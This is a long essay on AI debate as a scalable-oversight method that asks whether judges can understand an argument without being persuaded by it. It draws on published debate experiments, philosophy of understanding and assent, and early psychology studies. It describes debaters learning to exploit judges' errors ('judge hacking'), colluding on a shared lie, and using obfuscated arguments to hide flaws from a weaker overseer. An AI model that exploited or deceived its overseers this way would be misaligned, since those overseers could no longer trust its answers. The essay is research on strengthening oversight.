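# Whether judges in AI debate can follow an argument without being persuaded by it

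## The judge's task in AI debate

AI debate is a method of supervising AI systems. Two systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, reads the exchange and decides which side is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at the AI company OpenAI, proposed the method as a way to train systems on questions too hard for people to check unaided. Debate is part of scalable oversight, the search for ways to give accurate feedback to systems that know more or reason better than their supervisors.

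### From question to reward

In the simplest version of debate, two debaters see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks one winner, so the other debater loses. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer, until Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has no answer to that, Bob wins. By design, the debaters leave out nearly everything else that bears on the choice. When both are skilled and each picks the line of argument most likely to win, the one line they follow is evidence of how the others would have gone.

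Developers then use the verdict in reinforcement learning, a kind of training that gives each of a system's outputs a numerical reward and adjusts the system to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. Usually one model plays both sides. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) had one debater, Alice, write a solution to a mathematics problem and the other, Bob, criticise it. The judge was a weaker model that stayed fixed throughout the training. They sampled its decision eight times and averaged the votes. If six of the eight votes go to Alice, Alice receives a reward of 0.75 and Bob receives 0.25.

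Other designs reward a debater according to how strongly the judge prefers its answer. In the training runs that the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes, the main part of Alice's reward is the judge model's raw score for her answer minus its raw score for Bob's. This difference equals $\ln(p_A/p_B)$, where $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the probabilities the judge gives to Alice's answer and to Bob's. Bob receives the negative of this amount. A judge who is 60 per cent sure of Alice's answer gives the same verdict as one who is 90 per cent sure, but Alice receives about 0.4 in the first case and about 2.2 in the second.

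Neither calculation includes a term for which answer is true, so truth affects the result only through the judge. The 2018 proposal's central claim, that in a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, may make this reliance on the judge acceptable. If the claim holds, training should push both debaters towards honesty, and the finished system can answer questions without a debate. If it fails, the debaters may learn to win by exploiting the judge's systematic errors, which researchers call judge hacking.

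### Why the judge is weaker, and what to compare a debate with

A system can learn some tasks, such as labelling a picture, by imitating people who demonstrate them. There are other tasks that people cannot perform but can recognise when done well; Irving and colleagues give the example of a robot doing a backflip. A system can learn these through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people's ratings of its outputs supply the reward. But some answers have flaws too subtle for a person to detect, so a person's approval is not good evidence of their quality. A second system can point out such a flaw, but its criticism may also have flaws that somebody must point out, and a debate is the series of criticisms that results.

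The judge's weakness is part of the problem debate is meant to solve. Irving and Askell (2019) argue in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* that experiments are useful only if the debaters know more than the judge, since otherwise one could just ask the judge. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) work out in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to keep an AI research agent honest. They assume, among other things, that human judgments reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that reach the judge.

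In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy as a comparison condition to show what the second debater contributes. In consultancy, a single expert argues unopposed for one answer, and the judge may ask questions. The expert has a 50% chance of being assigned the wrong answer, and gets twice a debater's allowance of text so that the judge reads as much per round as in a debate. The researchers meant consultancy to represent a worst case of RLHF, in which raters cannot tell true outputs from false ones and training therefore teaches a system to sound truthful. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that everyday chatbot use has the same structure, because one person decides whether to accept one model's answer.

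Consultancy may be too easy for debate to beat, because a consultant who must defend a falsehood half the time is a worse adviser than most real systems. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) therefore also looks at open consultancy, where the consultant argues for the answer it would have picked itself. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) drops assigned sides from the debate as well, so the proposer defends its own solution and the critic is free to agree.

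The simplest baseline is a judge who sees only the question and the candidate answers. If judges do better with debate than with consultancy, where a single advocate argues for one answer, but no better than this baseline, debate may only have avoided the harm done by a lone advocate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) measured the baseline within the experiment instead of separately. Each judge chose an answer and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 both before and after reading the debate, which shows who changed their mind and in which direction.

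### Four judges of one debate

A judge's mind can change in more than one way. Suppose a debate is about which of two hospitals, North or South, is safer for a hip operation, and the right answer is South. The debaters and the judge all have the same table of 2,000 operations, 1,000 from each hospital.

Alice argues for North by citing the totals: 19 patients in 1,000 had complications at North, and 65 in 1,000 at South. Bob answers that 800 in 1,000 of South's patients are high-risk, compared with 100 in 1,000 of North's. Among high-risk patients, the complication rate is 8 per cent at South and 10 per cent at North; among low-risk patients, it is 0.5 per cent at South and 1 per cent at North. South does better with both groups and looks worse overall only because it takes more high-risk patients. Alice replies that the comparison depends on who decides which patients are high-risk. If South's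 surgeons move medium-risk patients into the high-risk group, the low-risk group loses its worst cases, the high-risk group gains mild ones, and both rates fall even though no patient does better. The debate ends before Bob can reply. The effect Alice describes is real, but it does not explain South's rates, because according to a footnote in the table, an outside registry graded the patients of both hospitals on one scale.

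Ruth, who started with no opinion, can restate Alice's argument. She can explain why regrouping would lower both rates, and she knows that a common scale would refute the argument. She misses the footnote, thinks it likely that South graded its own patients, and ends up believing that North is safer.

Martin also starts with no opinion and follows the argument just as well as Ruth does. Because he knows what evidence would refute it, he looks for that evidence, finds the footnote, and believes South.

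Joan stopped following the argument at the percentages. She was still undecided then, but Alice sounded assured and spoke last, and Joan now believes North. She could not say what would prove Alice wrong.

Pavel also lost track of the argument. Before the debate began, he thought South was safer because his aunt's operation there had gone well, and he still thinks so.

Ruth and Martin both comprehend the argument, meaning that they can restate it, say how its steps are meant to support the conclusion, and say what would refute it. To assent is to take a claim, or the conclusion of an argument, to be true. Ruth assents to Alice's conclusion, but Martin does not. Persuasion is a change in a judge's belief caused by an argument or its presentation, whether or not the change is warranted. Ruth and Joan were both persuaded. The verdict is the decision a judge records, and it can differ from what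 the judge believes. Under a rule that debaters must support their accusations, Ruth might award the debate to Bob because Alice gave no evidence of misgrading, but still think that North is safer.

If all four vote as they believe, they split two to two, and Alice gets the same reward for Ruth's vote as for Joan's. Pavel's vote counts as much as Martin's, even though the debate did not affect how Pavel voted.

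Persuasion in this sense includes good influence as well as bad. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed et al., 2024) also uses the word broadly, dividing persuasion into rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's scrutiny, according to *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), whereas manipulation works by undermining that scrutiny. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the two are hard to separate in practice. Alice's case is an example, because every figure is correct and the reasoning is respectable, but the footnote is missing. The distinction between comprehension and persuasive skill also applies to debaters. *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs* (De Wynter and Yuan, 2025) examines both whether language models can conduct an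 informal debate and whether they understand one.

### Taking in a case that may be false

Debate needs judges like Martin, who had to understand Alice's false case thoroughly before he could reject it. Judges cannot protect themselves by attending only to the true side, because they do not know which side that is. Debate is also meant for situations where Alice argues better than any of the four and has been rewarded in training for whatever persuaded judges like them.

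Bob is supposed to be the remedy, because he is just as skilled as Alice and gains by exposing her. But Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as a flaw. Even if Bob had had another turn and cited the footnote, Joan might not have seen what was wrong. Irving and colleagues had already worried in 2018 that judges might cling to a falsehood they already believed, or fail to follow the debate at all. They also admitted that training a powerful system to be as convincing as possible sounds like training it to deceive, but replied that the obvious ways of making the debate less competitive make it worse. If developers rewarded both debaters whenever both seemed honest, the two could settle on the same consistent lie, because nobody has a definition of honesty to put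 into the reward, and neither debater would gain by exposing the lie.

Irving and Askell describe debate as an amplifier. A judge who is strong enough can follow arguments they could never have invented, and so reaches better answers than before. If the judge is weak, the debaters' best strategy is to exploit that weakness. Irving and Askell suspect that a threshold of ability separates the two outcomes, though they call this only an intuition. Kenton and colleagues (2024) consider it a key uncertainty whether people can follow and accurately judge the arguments of a superhuman system.

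If understanding an argument involves accepting it, then Ruth's error was not due to inattention, and the most conscientious judges are the most vulnerable to a well-made falsehood. Some philosophers defend a thesis of this kind, called the understanding-assent link, according to which nobody can understand certain sentences or inferences without accepting them.

A judge has to understand more than Joan did, but no judge will understand everything that a far more capable system could say. Proponents of debate hope the debaters will narrow a vast question to one small point that the judge can check. This hope rests partly on an analogy with complexity theory. Obfuscated arguments are an obstacle to it because they are so large that neither the judge nor the opposing debater can find the flaw.

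Ruth and Joan cast the same vote, so an experimenter cannot tell from the vote alone whether it came from the judge's own grasp of the case or from a stronger debater's persuasion. The experimenter would need another measurement, such as what each judge could say about the argument afterwards, or how each would have voted had a less skilful debater made the same points.

### Knowing more and thinking better

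Experiments differ in the advantage they give the debaters over the judge. When Irving and colleagues wrote, no machine argued better than people, so they suggested letting the debaters see something the judge cannot, which in their words replaces "thinks better" with "knows more". This creates an information gap. When everyone sees the same material but the debaters are more able, there is a capability gap.

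In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, the debaters had read a science-fiction story, about 27,700 characters long on average, that the judge had not. In each turn a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 characters of verbatim quotation, which the software certified as genuine. A round of debate therefore revealed at most about 1.8 per cent of an average story. The debaters and judges came from the same group of 19 people, so the debaters' advantage was having read the story rather than greater ability.

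The hospital debate has a capability gap, since all four judges could see the footnote. If the table were hidden and the debaters could quote from it, the debate would have an information gap, and a single certified quotation from Bob might settle the matter even for Joan. A judge can gain from such a debate just by receiving facts. When the table is visible, the judge has to see why a fact matters, which is closer to the position of people supervising systems more capable than themselves. Kenton and colleagues covered both conditions in 2024, hiding an article from the judge in some tasks and hiding nothing in others, such as those in mathematics and logic. Elasky and colleagues let the judge see the problem and the proposed solution, and distinguish judges who treat the critic's words as a claim to verify, as Martin does, from judges who treat them as testimony to summarise.

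A capability gap is harder to measure than a hidden text. Carro and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater, and chose as judges people without expertise in the subject and models with lower scores on standard benchmarks. They acknowledge that benchmark scores are a limited measure, but prefer them because they reflect a general advantage, including in persuasiveness. But when debaters are both more persuasive than the judge and more knowledgeable about the subject, either advantage could explain the verdict.

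## Philosophical arguments on whether understanding requires assent

In the hospital debate, Ruth understood Alice's argument and came to believe its conclusion. Whether understanding alone could have led her to believe it depends on what she understood. She understood sentences, such as "South graded its own patients". She followed an inference from the regrouping of patients to a fall in both complication rates. She also saw why someone might take the possibility of regrouping as a good reason to distrust South's figures. Philosophers have linked each of these three kinds of understanding to assent, but for such different reasons that an answer for one settles little about the others.

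There is no reason to expect that understanding an ordinary sentence requires assenting to it. A reader can understand "South graded its own patients" without knowing whether it did. *Understanding what was said* (Longworth, 2018) proposes that understanding a speaker's words is sometimes little more than entertaining what they said, or having the thought in mind. The better-known account holds that understanding is knowing what the speaker said. Neither account requires the hearer to agree. Defenders of a link between understanding and assent therefore limit it to sentences and inferences so elementary that anyone who did not accept them would seem not to know what the words mean.

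### The strict link

Timothy Williamson, who opposes the view that understanding requires assent, gives its standard formulation in *The Philosophy of Philosophy* (2007): for a suitable sentence *s*, necessarily, whoever understands *s* assents to *s*. His example is "Every vixen is a female fox." Someone who believes the sentence but finds it too silly to say aloud still assents to it. Williamson states a parallel thesis about thoughts, on which whoever grasps the thought necessarily assents to it, whatever language they speak. Because the original thesis is about necessity, agreement among all actual English speakers would not establish it, and one possible person who understands the sentence without believing it would refute it.

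Paul Grice and Peter Strawson gave the thesis that understanding requires assent much of its appeal with two examples from 1956, which *Are There Understanding-Assent Links?* (Wikforss, 2010) retells. Suppose somebody says that a neighbour's three-year-old understands Russell's Theory of Types, a technical part of mathematical logic. You would not believe it, but if the child expounded the theory, you would have to accept it. Now suppose the same person says that the three-year-old is an adult, and insists that this is not a figure of speech. You would conclude that the speaker does not know what one of the words means. Grice and Strawson were answering W. V. Quine, who had attacked the idea that some truths, called analytic, are true because of what they mean.

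Paul Boghossian wanted a link between understanding and assent because it would help explain how people know that basic inferences are valid. People know that "Mary ate the apple" follows from "Mary ate the apple and the pear". They did not learn this by watching Mary, and any argument they gave for it would probably use steps just as basic. But if understanding "and" partly consists in being disposed to make this inference, then anyone who understands the word has that disposition and needs no further evidence to be entitled to the inference. Boghossian (2020), in *Reply to Williamson on Intuition, Understanding, and the A Priori*, calls this the constitutive type of justification.

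Even if understanding a sentence requires assenting to it, it doesn't follow that understanding it gives knowledge. The course handout *Is anything knowable on the basis of understanding alone?* (2011) separates the claims that whoever understands a sentence assents to it, knows it, or is justified in believing it. Only the claim about knowledge implies that the sentence is true. Wikforss points out that understanding a word might require people to believe something false. Many philosophers think that competence with a vague word such as "heap" includes accepting that one grain of sand never makes the difference between a heap and a non-heap. That principle must be false, because if it were applied each time a grain was removed from a heap of a million, it would eventually imply that a single grain is a heap.

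If such cases are real, they are the worst ones for anyone who must judge arguments, because competent speakers are disposed to accept every step even though the conclusion is absurd. So even if understanding an argument did strictly require assent, that would not guarantee that the resulting beliefs were true.

### Williamson's counterexamples

Williamson argues against the claim that understanding a sentence requires assenting to it. He uses the example "Every vixen is a vixen", for which the claim should be easiest to defend, and imagines two people who understand the sentence but do not accept it.

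Peter thinks that "Every F is a G" logically entails "There is at least one F". He has also come to believe, from reading things on the internet, that there are no vixens. It follows from these two beliefs that "Every vixen is a vixen" is not true, since if it were, there would have to be a vixen.

Stephen's theory is about vagueness and involves no strange beliefs about animals. He takes "vixen" to be a vague word, and he thinks that applying a vague word to a borderline case yields a statement that is neither true nor false. In his view, some instances of "if this is a vixen, it is a vixen" therefore lack a truth value, and so does the generalisation that covers them all. He does not assent to the generalisation, though he does not call it false either.

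Most logicians would say that both men are wrong, but it is hard to find anything about English that they don't know. They talk about foxes, and say that every bus is late, just as their neighbours do. We can imagine that both have published articles on the logic of "every" and insist they mean by it what everybody else means. A language lesson would not help either of them. Someone can have a mistaken theory of a word and still use it with its ordinary meaning. Otherwise, most disagreements among linguists would be impossible.

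Unlike Peter and Stephen, Vann McGee is a real person, a distinguished logician who in 1985 published what he took to be counterexamples to modus ponens, the rule that from "if A then B" and "A" one may infer "B". Philosophers often say that understanding "if" requires being willing to infer this way. McGee's best-known case is the American presidential election of 1980. Polls put the Republican Ronald Reagan far ahead of the Democrat Jimmy Carter, with a second Republican, John Anderson, a distant third. People who knew the polls had good reason to believe that a Republican would win, and that if a Republican won, then if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would. But they had no reason to believe that if Reagan didn't win, Anderson would, because the winner would almost certainly have been Carter.

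Suppose Reagan has a 90 per cent chance of winning, Carter 9 and Anderson 1. The conditional premise is certain, because there are only two Republicans in the race. The other premise, that a Republican will win, has a probability of 91 per cent, so the two premises together do as well. But if Reagan loses, Anderson's chance is 1 in 10. Confidence falls from 91 per cent to 10 in a single application of the rule, and small doubts adding up across several uncertain premises could not explain so large a drop.

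Williamson's argument does not depend on whether McGee's proposed counterexamples to modus ponens work, because in either case somebody understands "if" and rejects the rule. If they work, a competent speaker should sometimes refuse an inference by modus ponens. If they fail, as the majority thinks, McGee has made a mistake in logic, but nobody could seriously maintain that he does not know what "if" means.

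Defenders of the link have tried to redescribe these people. One suggestion is that Peter is still disposed to assent but his theory blocks the disposition, as handcuffs stop a prisoner from hitting out. Williamson replies that Peter may have lost the disposition altogether, and that nothing anyone could say would change his mind. Defenders could instead look for the disposition in some mechanism of which Peter is unaware. *Is anything knowable on the basis of understanding alone?* observes that this relies on a guess about how human brains handle logic. Even a correct guess would give a fact only about human beings, whereas the thesis concerns anyone who could possibly understand the sentence.

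Another suggestion is that these speakers only partly understand their words. Tyler Burge described a patient who says he has arthritis in his thigh. Arthritis affects only the joints, so Burge says the patient grasps the concept incompletely but can still talk about arthritis by relying on the community's use of the word. But the patient would defer to a doctor, whereas McGee, who publishes on conditionals in the best journals, has nobody to defer to.

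According to Williamson, these people are competent because of how they use the word as a whole. A speaker can be unorthodox at one point and still understand the word if they are orthodox enough elsewhere. He also argues from what languages are for, in a passage that Rattan and Wikforss (2017) quote at length in *Is Understanding Epistemic in Nature?*. An innovative thinker may later question, for intelligible reasons, a claim that now looks true by definition, and a language whose rules excluded that doubt in advance would stop its speakers from learning from it. Rattan and Wikforss disagree with much of what Williamson concludes, but they call his case against the strict link devastating.

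### The pull of an inference

Boghossian replies that Williamson tested for the wrong thing. He links understanding to what a person finds *primitively compelling*, meaning what compels them when they consider it by itself, without drawing on anything else they believe. In his version of Williamson's example, the expert is called Vanna and the word is "and". Vanna develops theoretical doubts about inferring "A" from "A and B", and stops accepting the inference.

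Boghossian distinguishes two stages in the career of someone who rejects the inference from "A and B" to "A". At the earlier stage, she says she sees why people infer that Mary ate the apple from the fact that Mary ate the apple and the pear, but that the same pattern runs into trouble in a remote field such as quantum mechanics. She rejects the rule, all things considered, but still feels its pull. She is no counterexample to the link between understanding and assent, because the link requires only that pull. At the later stage, she no longer feels it. She knows that other people make the inference, but can explain this only by their upbringing. She would then be a counterexample if she still had our concept of "and", but Boghossian doubts that she does. He notes that "simultaneous" expressed a different concept after Einstein than before, and that saying so is no criticism of Einstein.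 He challenges Williamson to describe a child, with no theories about logic, who learns "and" for the first time while seeing nothing in the inference from "A and B" to "A".

Williamson answers that the later Vanna still remembers what it was like to make the inference, can imagine being someone who still makes it, expects others to make it, and argues fluently with them. She feels that she has struggled free of a common fallacy. Boghossian replies that this begs the question, because the dispute is about whether she can still have thoughts involving "and". Neither can settle the matter in a way the other must accept. The example of the child does favour Boghossian, though, because the child lacks the professional standing that makes it so easy to assume Vanna is competent.

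Their agreement about the earlier Vanna matters more for the relation between understanding and belief than their deadlock over the later one. Both hold that she understands "and" perfectly while rejecting the inference. Boghossian therefore now links understanding to a temptation, which a person can resist, rather than to taking something to be true.

Paolo Casalegno describes a case that separates two things Ruth did, understanding sentences and following an argument. His Mary has a disability that makes her incapable of any inference, but she describes what she sees correctly, saying "The box is red and the book is blue" when that is true. It seems natural to say that she knows what "and" means. Boghossian objects that she lacks full mastery of the word, and that the case would be hard to repeat with "if", for which there is no scene to look at. He also notes that Casalegno has only replaced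 one competence required for understanding with another. Boghossian may be right, but Mary could still understand a great many of the sentences in a debate without ever following the argument they form.

### Looser links

Wikforss agrees with Williamson that no single sentence is a test of understanding, but she denies that this makes belief irrelevant to understanding. She points out that Williamson gives each deviant speaker a background that makes the deviance intelligible. Peter has his theory of "every", and the person who thinks a three-year-old is an adult believes that many toddlers pretend to be eighteen to vote, or that polluted water has slowed their development. If someone without such a background kept denying that vixens are female foxes, gave no reason, and rejected the related inferences too, Wikforss thinks nobody would call that person competent.

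She concludes that the link is holistic. To mean orangutan by "orangutan", a speaker need not hold any particular belief about orangutans, but interpreting the word in the ordinary way must attribute to them a reasonable set of beliefs. Somebody who says "I drink orangutans for breakfast" may have bought an expensive quack remedy. If we find no such explanation, and the drink turns out to be orange and sold in cartons, it is better to conclude that they mean orange juice.

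Williamson replies that shared beliefs make conversation easier, but that a practical condition on useful conversation is not a condition on understanding. Wikforss answers that if the condition were only practical, a speaker could be unorthodox at every point and still understand, which is very hard to believe. Her argument is convincing as far as it goes, but it leaves open how much unorthodoxy is too much. She expects the answer to involve a principle of charity, under which interpreters should prefer readings that make people reasonable, but she does not work it out.

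Rattan and Wikforss propose a view between the strict and holistic ones, on which full understanding requires assent to certain truths but partial understanding does not. They cannot appeal to deference to apply this view to experts like McGee, so they use critical reflection and deep disagreement to distinguish full from partial understanding. Wikforss had been sceptical of the idea of full understanding in her earlier paper, where she asked what it could add to simply meaning the right thing by a word. The view is also risky to use in an argument, because if people who disagree with an elementary claim can always be said to understand it incompletely, no amount of competence will ever count as evidence against the claim.

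Warren (2021), in *Defending understanding-assent links*, sees no need to retreat to holism, because Williamson has not established that links to particular sentences and rules fail. He distinguishes rejecting a sentence from merely failing to accept it, which is roughly the difference between Peter and Stephen. He also borrows a distinction between hermeneutic and revolutionary proposals from the philosophy of mathematics. A hermeneutic critic of modus ponens claims that the rule never governed "if" as people already use it, while a revolutionary critic recommends that people stop following the rule.

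McGee's example belongs with the hermeneutic proposals, since it concerns what newspaper readers already believed in 1980. A defender of the link between understanding and assent can reply that McGee may still use modus ponens and misdescribe his own practice, as people often misstate a rule of grammar that they follow when they talk. A revolutionary who really gave up the rule would have no such practice, and would look more like someone who had introduced a new word. But this defence only protects a link between understanding and a habit of reasoning, and people can have the habit while sincerely believing that the rule is invalid. Williamson can also imagine someone who has lost the habit as well, which returns the argument to the case of the later Vanna.

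Warren also rejects the charge that belief in such links is dogmatic. The charge might arise in a debate because a speaker who could say "if you doubt this step, you have not understood it" would have an answer to every objection. But even if some links exist, the speaker would still have to show that the disputed step was one of the elementary ones, and steps worth disputing are rarely elementary.

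One might object that both strategies give up what made the link attractive. If a defence covers only some sentences, Williamson's counterexamples still apply to the rest, and the holistic link offers no single test of whether a speaker understands. A normativist version of the link tries to restore the test by changing what the speaker has to accept. On this view, understanding "vixen" requires assenting to the social rule that prescribes believing that every vixen is a female fox, but it doesn't require holding that belief. Peter can pass this test, since he may well grant that English has the rule while refusing to follow it.

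The proposal depends on what it means to assent to a rule. If it is enough to know that English speakers have the rule, then a foreign linguist can pass the test by observation, and understanding requires only a belief about how people talk. If one must endorse the rule, then Peter seems to fail again, because he might think it is a bad rule. In both cases the speaker accepts something about how words are used but nothing about foxes or hospitals.

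### From steps to whole arguments

Even if Boghossian is right about elementary inferences, and even if the strict link holds for them, a judge in a debate has to deal with whole arguments, which also have premises.

*What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (Carroll, 1895) discusses an argument from Euclid's geometry. The premises are (A) that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. The conclusion is (Z) that the two sides are equal to each other. Early in the dialogue, Achilles agrees that a reader might accept that Z must be true if A and B are, and still not accept A and B. He says such a reader had better give up Euclid and take to football, but he does not say that the reader has misunderstood the argument.

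In Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles", the Tortoise plays a reader who accepts premises A and B but not the hypothetical proposition (C) that if A and B are true, the conclusion Z must be true. When Achilles asks him to accept C, the Tortoise does, but he still does not accept Z because he has not yet granted (D) that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Achilles writes down D, and then needs a further proposition of the same kind, E. When the narrator returns some months later, they have reached the thousand-and-first step.

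The usual lesson drawn from Lewis Carroll's "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" is that a rule of inference cannot serve as just another premise. A person can assent to every premise and still never draw the conclusion, because drawing it is a further act. Those who think understanding requires assent will add that if the Tortoise truly feels no pull towards the conclusion, he has not understood "if". They may be right, but very few judges are like the Tortoise. Much more common is the reader who accepts that the conclusion follows from the premises but does not accept the premises.

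In the hospital debate, Martin followed the argument without being persuaded by it. He accepted that if South had graded its own patients, its lower rates would not show that it was safer, but he denied that South had graded them. Ruth accepted the same conditional and also believed that South had graded its own patients, though she did not get that belief from the inference.

A valid argument rules out only one combination, true premises with a false conclusion, and leaves a person free to choose among the others. Someone who is certain that Z is false can therefore infer that A or B is false. Mathematicians reason this way deliberately. To prove that no fraction equals the square root of two, they suppose that some fraction in lowest terms does, and derive that its numerator and denominator are both even, which is impossible in lowest terms. Anyone who follows the proof is reasoning from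 a false supposition, and usually knows that it is false. Some rules of formal logic discharge a premise, so that the conclusion no longer depends on it, and Warren notes that these rules model the ordinary practice of reasoning under a supposition.

A judge can understand an argument and withhold assent without denying any of its premises. Suppose an argument has ten independent premises, and the judge is 90 per cent sure of each. The chance that all ten are true is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35 per cent. The judge may therefore be right to believe each premise, and right to think the reasoning valid, even though the argument has not made the conclusion more likely than not. (The conclusion might still be true for some other reason.) An argument with a hundred small steps can give its conclusion very little support, even if each step seems fine.

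David Hume described how a reader can understand an argument, find nothing wrong with it, and still not believe it. His example was George Berkeley's case against matter, which he restates in "Of the Academical or Sceptical Philosophy", the last section of his *Enquiry concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Modern philosophers, Hume writes, agree that colour, heat and hardness exist only in the mind that perceives them. But our idea of extension (size and shape) comes entirely from sight and touch, and nobody can conceive of an extended thing that is neither visible nor tangible. So extension also exists only in the mind. Without these qualities, all that remains of matter is "a certain unknown, inexplicable something", which a sceptic would hardly bother to dispute.

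In a note to this passage, Hume remarks that Berkeley's arguments admit of no answer and produce no conviction. A member of the public once asked a panel of philosophers whether this was a succinct statement of bigotry. Burnham (2006) replied that "conviction" is a psychological term here, and that Hume thought scepticism was rationally possible but psychologically impossible. This explains the remark but doesn't fully answer the accusation, since a bigot's inability to believe something is also psychological. But a reader may have better evidence that tables exist than that all of Berkeley's premises are true, and in that case disbelief is reasonable even before anyone has found the false premise. This doesn't settle when a judge should distrust a clever argument in the same way.

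A reader like Hume's is possible, whether or not such a reader is reasonable, and this is evidence against any link between understanding a whole argument and believing its conclusion. Unlike Martin, this reader cannot name a premise to deny. Hume says that a sceptical philosopher seems, "for the time at least", to destroy all conviction while pressing these arguments, and that it takes the ordinary business of life to make the philosopher's principles "vanish like smoke". A debate judge usually gives a verdict as soon as the last speech ends, before ordinary life can weaken the argument's effect.

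### Habermas on understanding reasons

Carroll and Hume show that one can understand a case without accepting it, but not that one can understand it and remain neutral. The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (in English from 1984) that anyone interpreting other people's reasons has to take a position on them.

His argument starts from the difference between a reason and a cause. We can describe what made a stone fall without asking whether it fell correctly. But to understand why someone holds a belief or follows a practice, we need to know their reasons. A reason is meant to justify something, and we grasp it only when we see how it would do so. To see that, we have to use standards of good and bad justification, and we can only use standards we find intelligible ourselves. So an interpreter has to become a virtual participant in the discussion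 rather than a mere observer, and assess, at least silently, whether the reason is good.

A natural objection is that describing a reason differs from judging it. A historian of medicine can report that a physician bled a feverish patient because he thought an excess of blood caused fever. She can also explain how the treatment was meant to follow from the theory and predict which patients he would have treated differently, all of which is still description. A follower of Habermas can reply that she has judged the theory and that her judgment guides her work. Because she thinks the theory is false, she asks why physicians kept believing it, which she would not ask in the same way about their belief that wounds bleed.

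This reply works better for historians who know how events turned out than for a reader who does not yet know whether the reason is sound, which is normal for a judge halfway through a debate. Such a reader can say what would count for and against the reason while suspending judgment on it. Habermas's argument goes wrong in its last step, from using standards of justification to giving a verdict by them. A chess player can know what would make a move good or bad before working out the opponent's reply and deciding which it is. If Habermas counts suspending judgment as taking a position, his claim is hard to dispute but requires very little. If he does not, the reader who suspends judgment is a counterexample.

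Even the full claim would not link understanding to assent, because the position taken may be a rejection. Habermas's own moral theory depends on this possibility. In the introduction to Habermas's *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1990), Thomas McCarthy explains that for Habermas a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could accept its consequences in a real discussion. Each participant must try to see the matter from everyone else's perspective but keeps the right to answer "yes" or "no" to the reasons offered. Their agreement would be worthless if understanding why others found a reason good already meant accepting it.

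Habermas's claim is partly right, because nobody understands a reason by treating it as a noise that people make. Joan could have repeated some of Alice's sentences, but she had stopped following the argument, so she was in no position to accept or reject the reasoning in them.

### The strongest link that survives

Any defensible link between understanding and assent has to allow for Peter, McGee, the earlier Vanna and Hume's reader. The strongest such link applies to elementary inferences. On this view, anyone who fully understands the words feels the pull of the inference when considering it in isolation, and shares enough other beliefs with competent speakers for their own use of the words to make sense. The claim about shared beliefs is more secure, because Wikforss's case for it assumes only that nobody could be unorthodox about everything. The claim about feeling a pull rests on Boghossian's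 verdict about the later Vanna, which Williamson disputes.

A judge can meet both requirements without believing anything that the debaters dispute. Ruth had to share many of Alice's beliefs about hospitals, patients and percentages, and she had to feel that certain small steps were right. Beyond that, she only had to suppose that South graded its own patients and see where that led. Her mistake was to start believing it, and no link between understanding and assent that survives Williamson's examples made her do so. This part of philosophy therefore doesn't support the thesis that conscientious judges must be persuaded by whatever they understand.

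The judge has to track both what follows from what and which premises the evidence supports. Vague words make this harder. "Safe", "fair" and "high-risk" are as vague as "heap", so a debater can argue that moving one more patient by one point on a scale never turns a fair grading into an unfair one, then repeat the step until the grading is absurd. A judge who understands the word "fair" may find every repetition plausible. The judge should reject the conclusion even without being able to say at which patient the argument failed, which is hard for a judge who thinks that each verdict needs a named error.

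These arguments concern what understanding requires of any possible thinker. As a matter of psychology, people may still believe a claim as they understand it and can reject it only afterwards, as Spinoza argued against Descartes.

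## Psychological experiments on comprehension, belief and persuasion

Descartes thought that people first understand a claim and then accept or reject it in a separate act. The intellect presents a complete thought, and the will assents to it or dissents from it, as Marušić (2017) explains in *Judgment and belief, in early modern philosophy*. Spinoza thought that understanding a claim and accepting it were a single act, because every idea is already an affirmation. On his view, people can disbelieve a claim only after first accepting it.

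On Spinoza's view, Ruth and Martin both believed for a moment that South had graded its own patients, because understanding Alice's suggestion meant believing it. Martin then found the footnote and gave up the belief. Giving up a belief takes extra effort, which a tired or hurried judge may not make. Such a judge would be left believing the claim if Spinoza was right, but undecided if Descartes was right.

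### Interrupting people as they read

People who have time to think reach the same conclusions on either account, so their conclusions cannot show which account is right. In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) compare the mind to a library. One librarian puts red tags on fiction and blue tags on non-fiction, so an untagged book is one that nobody has examined. Another saves effort by tagging only fiction, so a new novel that has not yet been tagged looks like non-fiction. To find out which system a library uses, one has to ask about a new book before the librarian has examined it.

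In the experiment, 35 students read made-up definitions, such as "A twyrin is a doctor", that they took to be from Hopi, a Native American language. Each definition stayed on the screen for eight seconds. After a pause, the word "true" or "false" usually appeared. On some trials a tone sounded three-quarters of a second later, and the students had to press a button as fast as they could. At the end they answered questions such as "Is a twyrin a doctor?" by choosing between "true", "false", "no information" and "never seen".

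If people begin by accepting what they read, the tone should make them remember false definitions as true, but not true ones as false. If accepting and rejecting are two outcomes of one process, the tone should increase both errors equally. The table gives the results, with the last column calculated from the other two.

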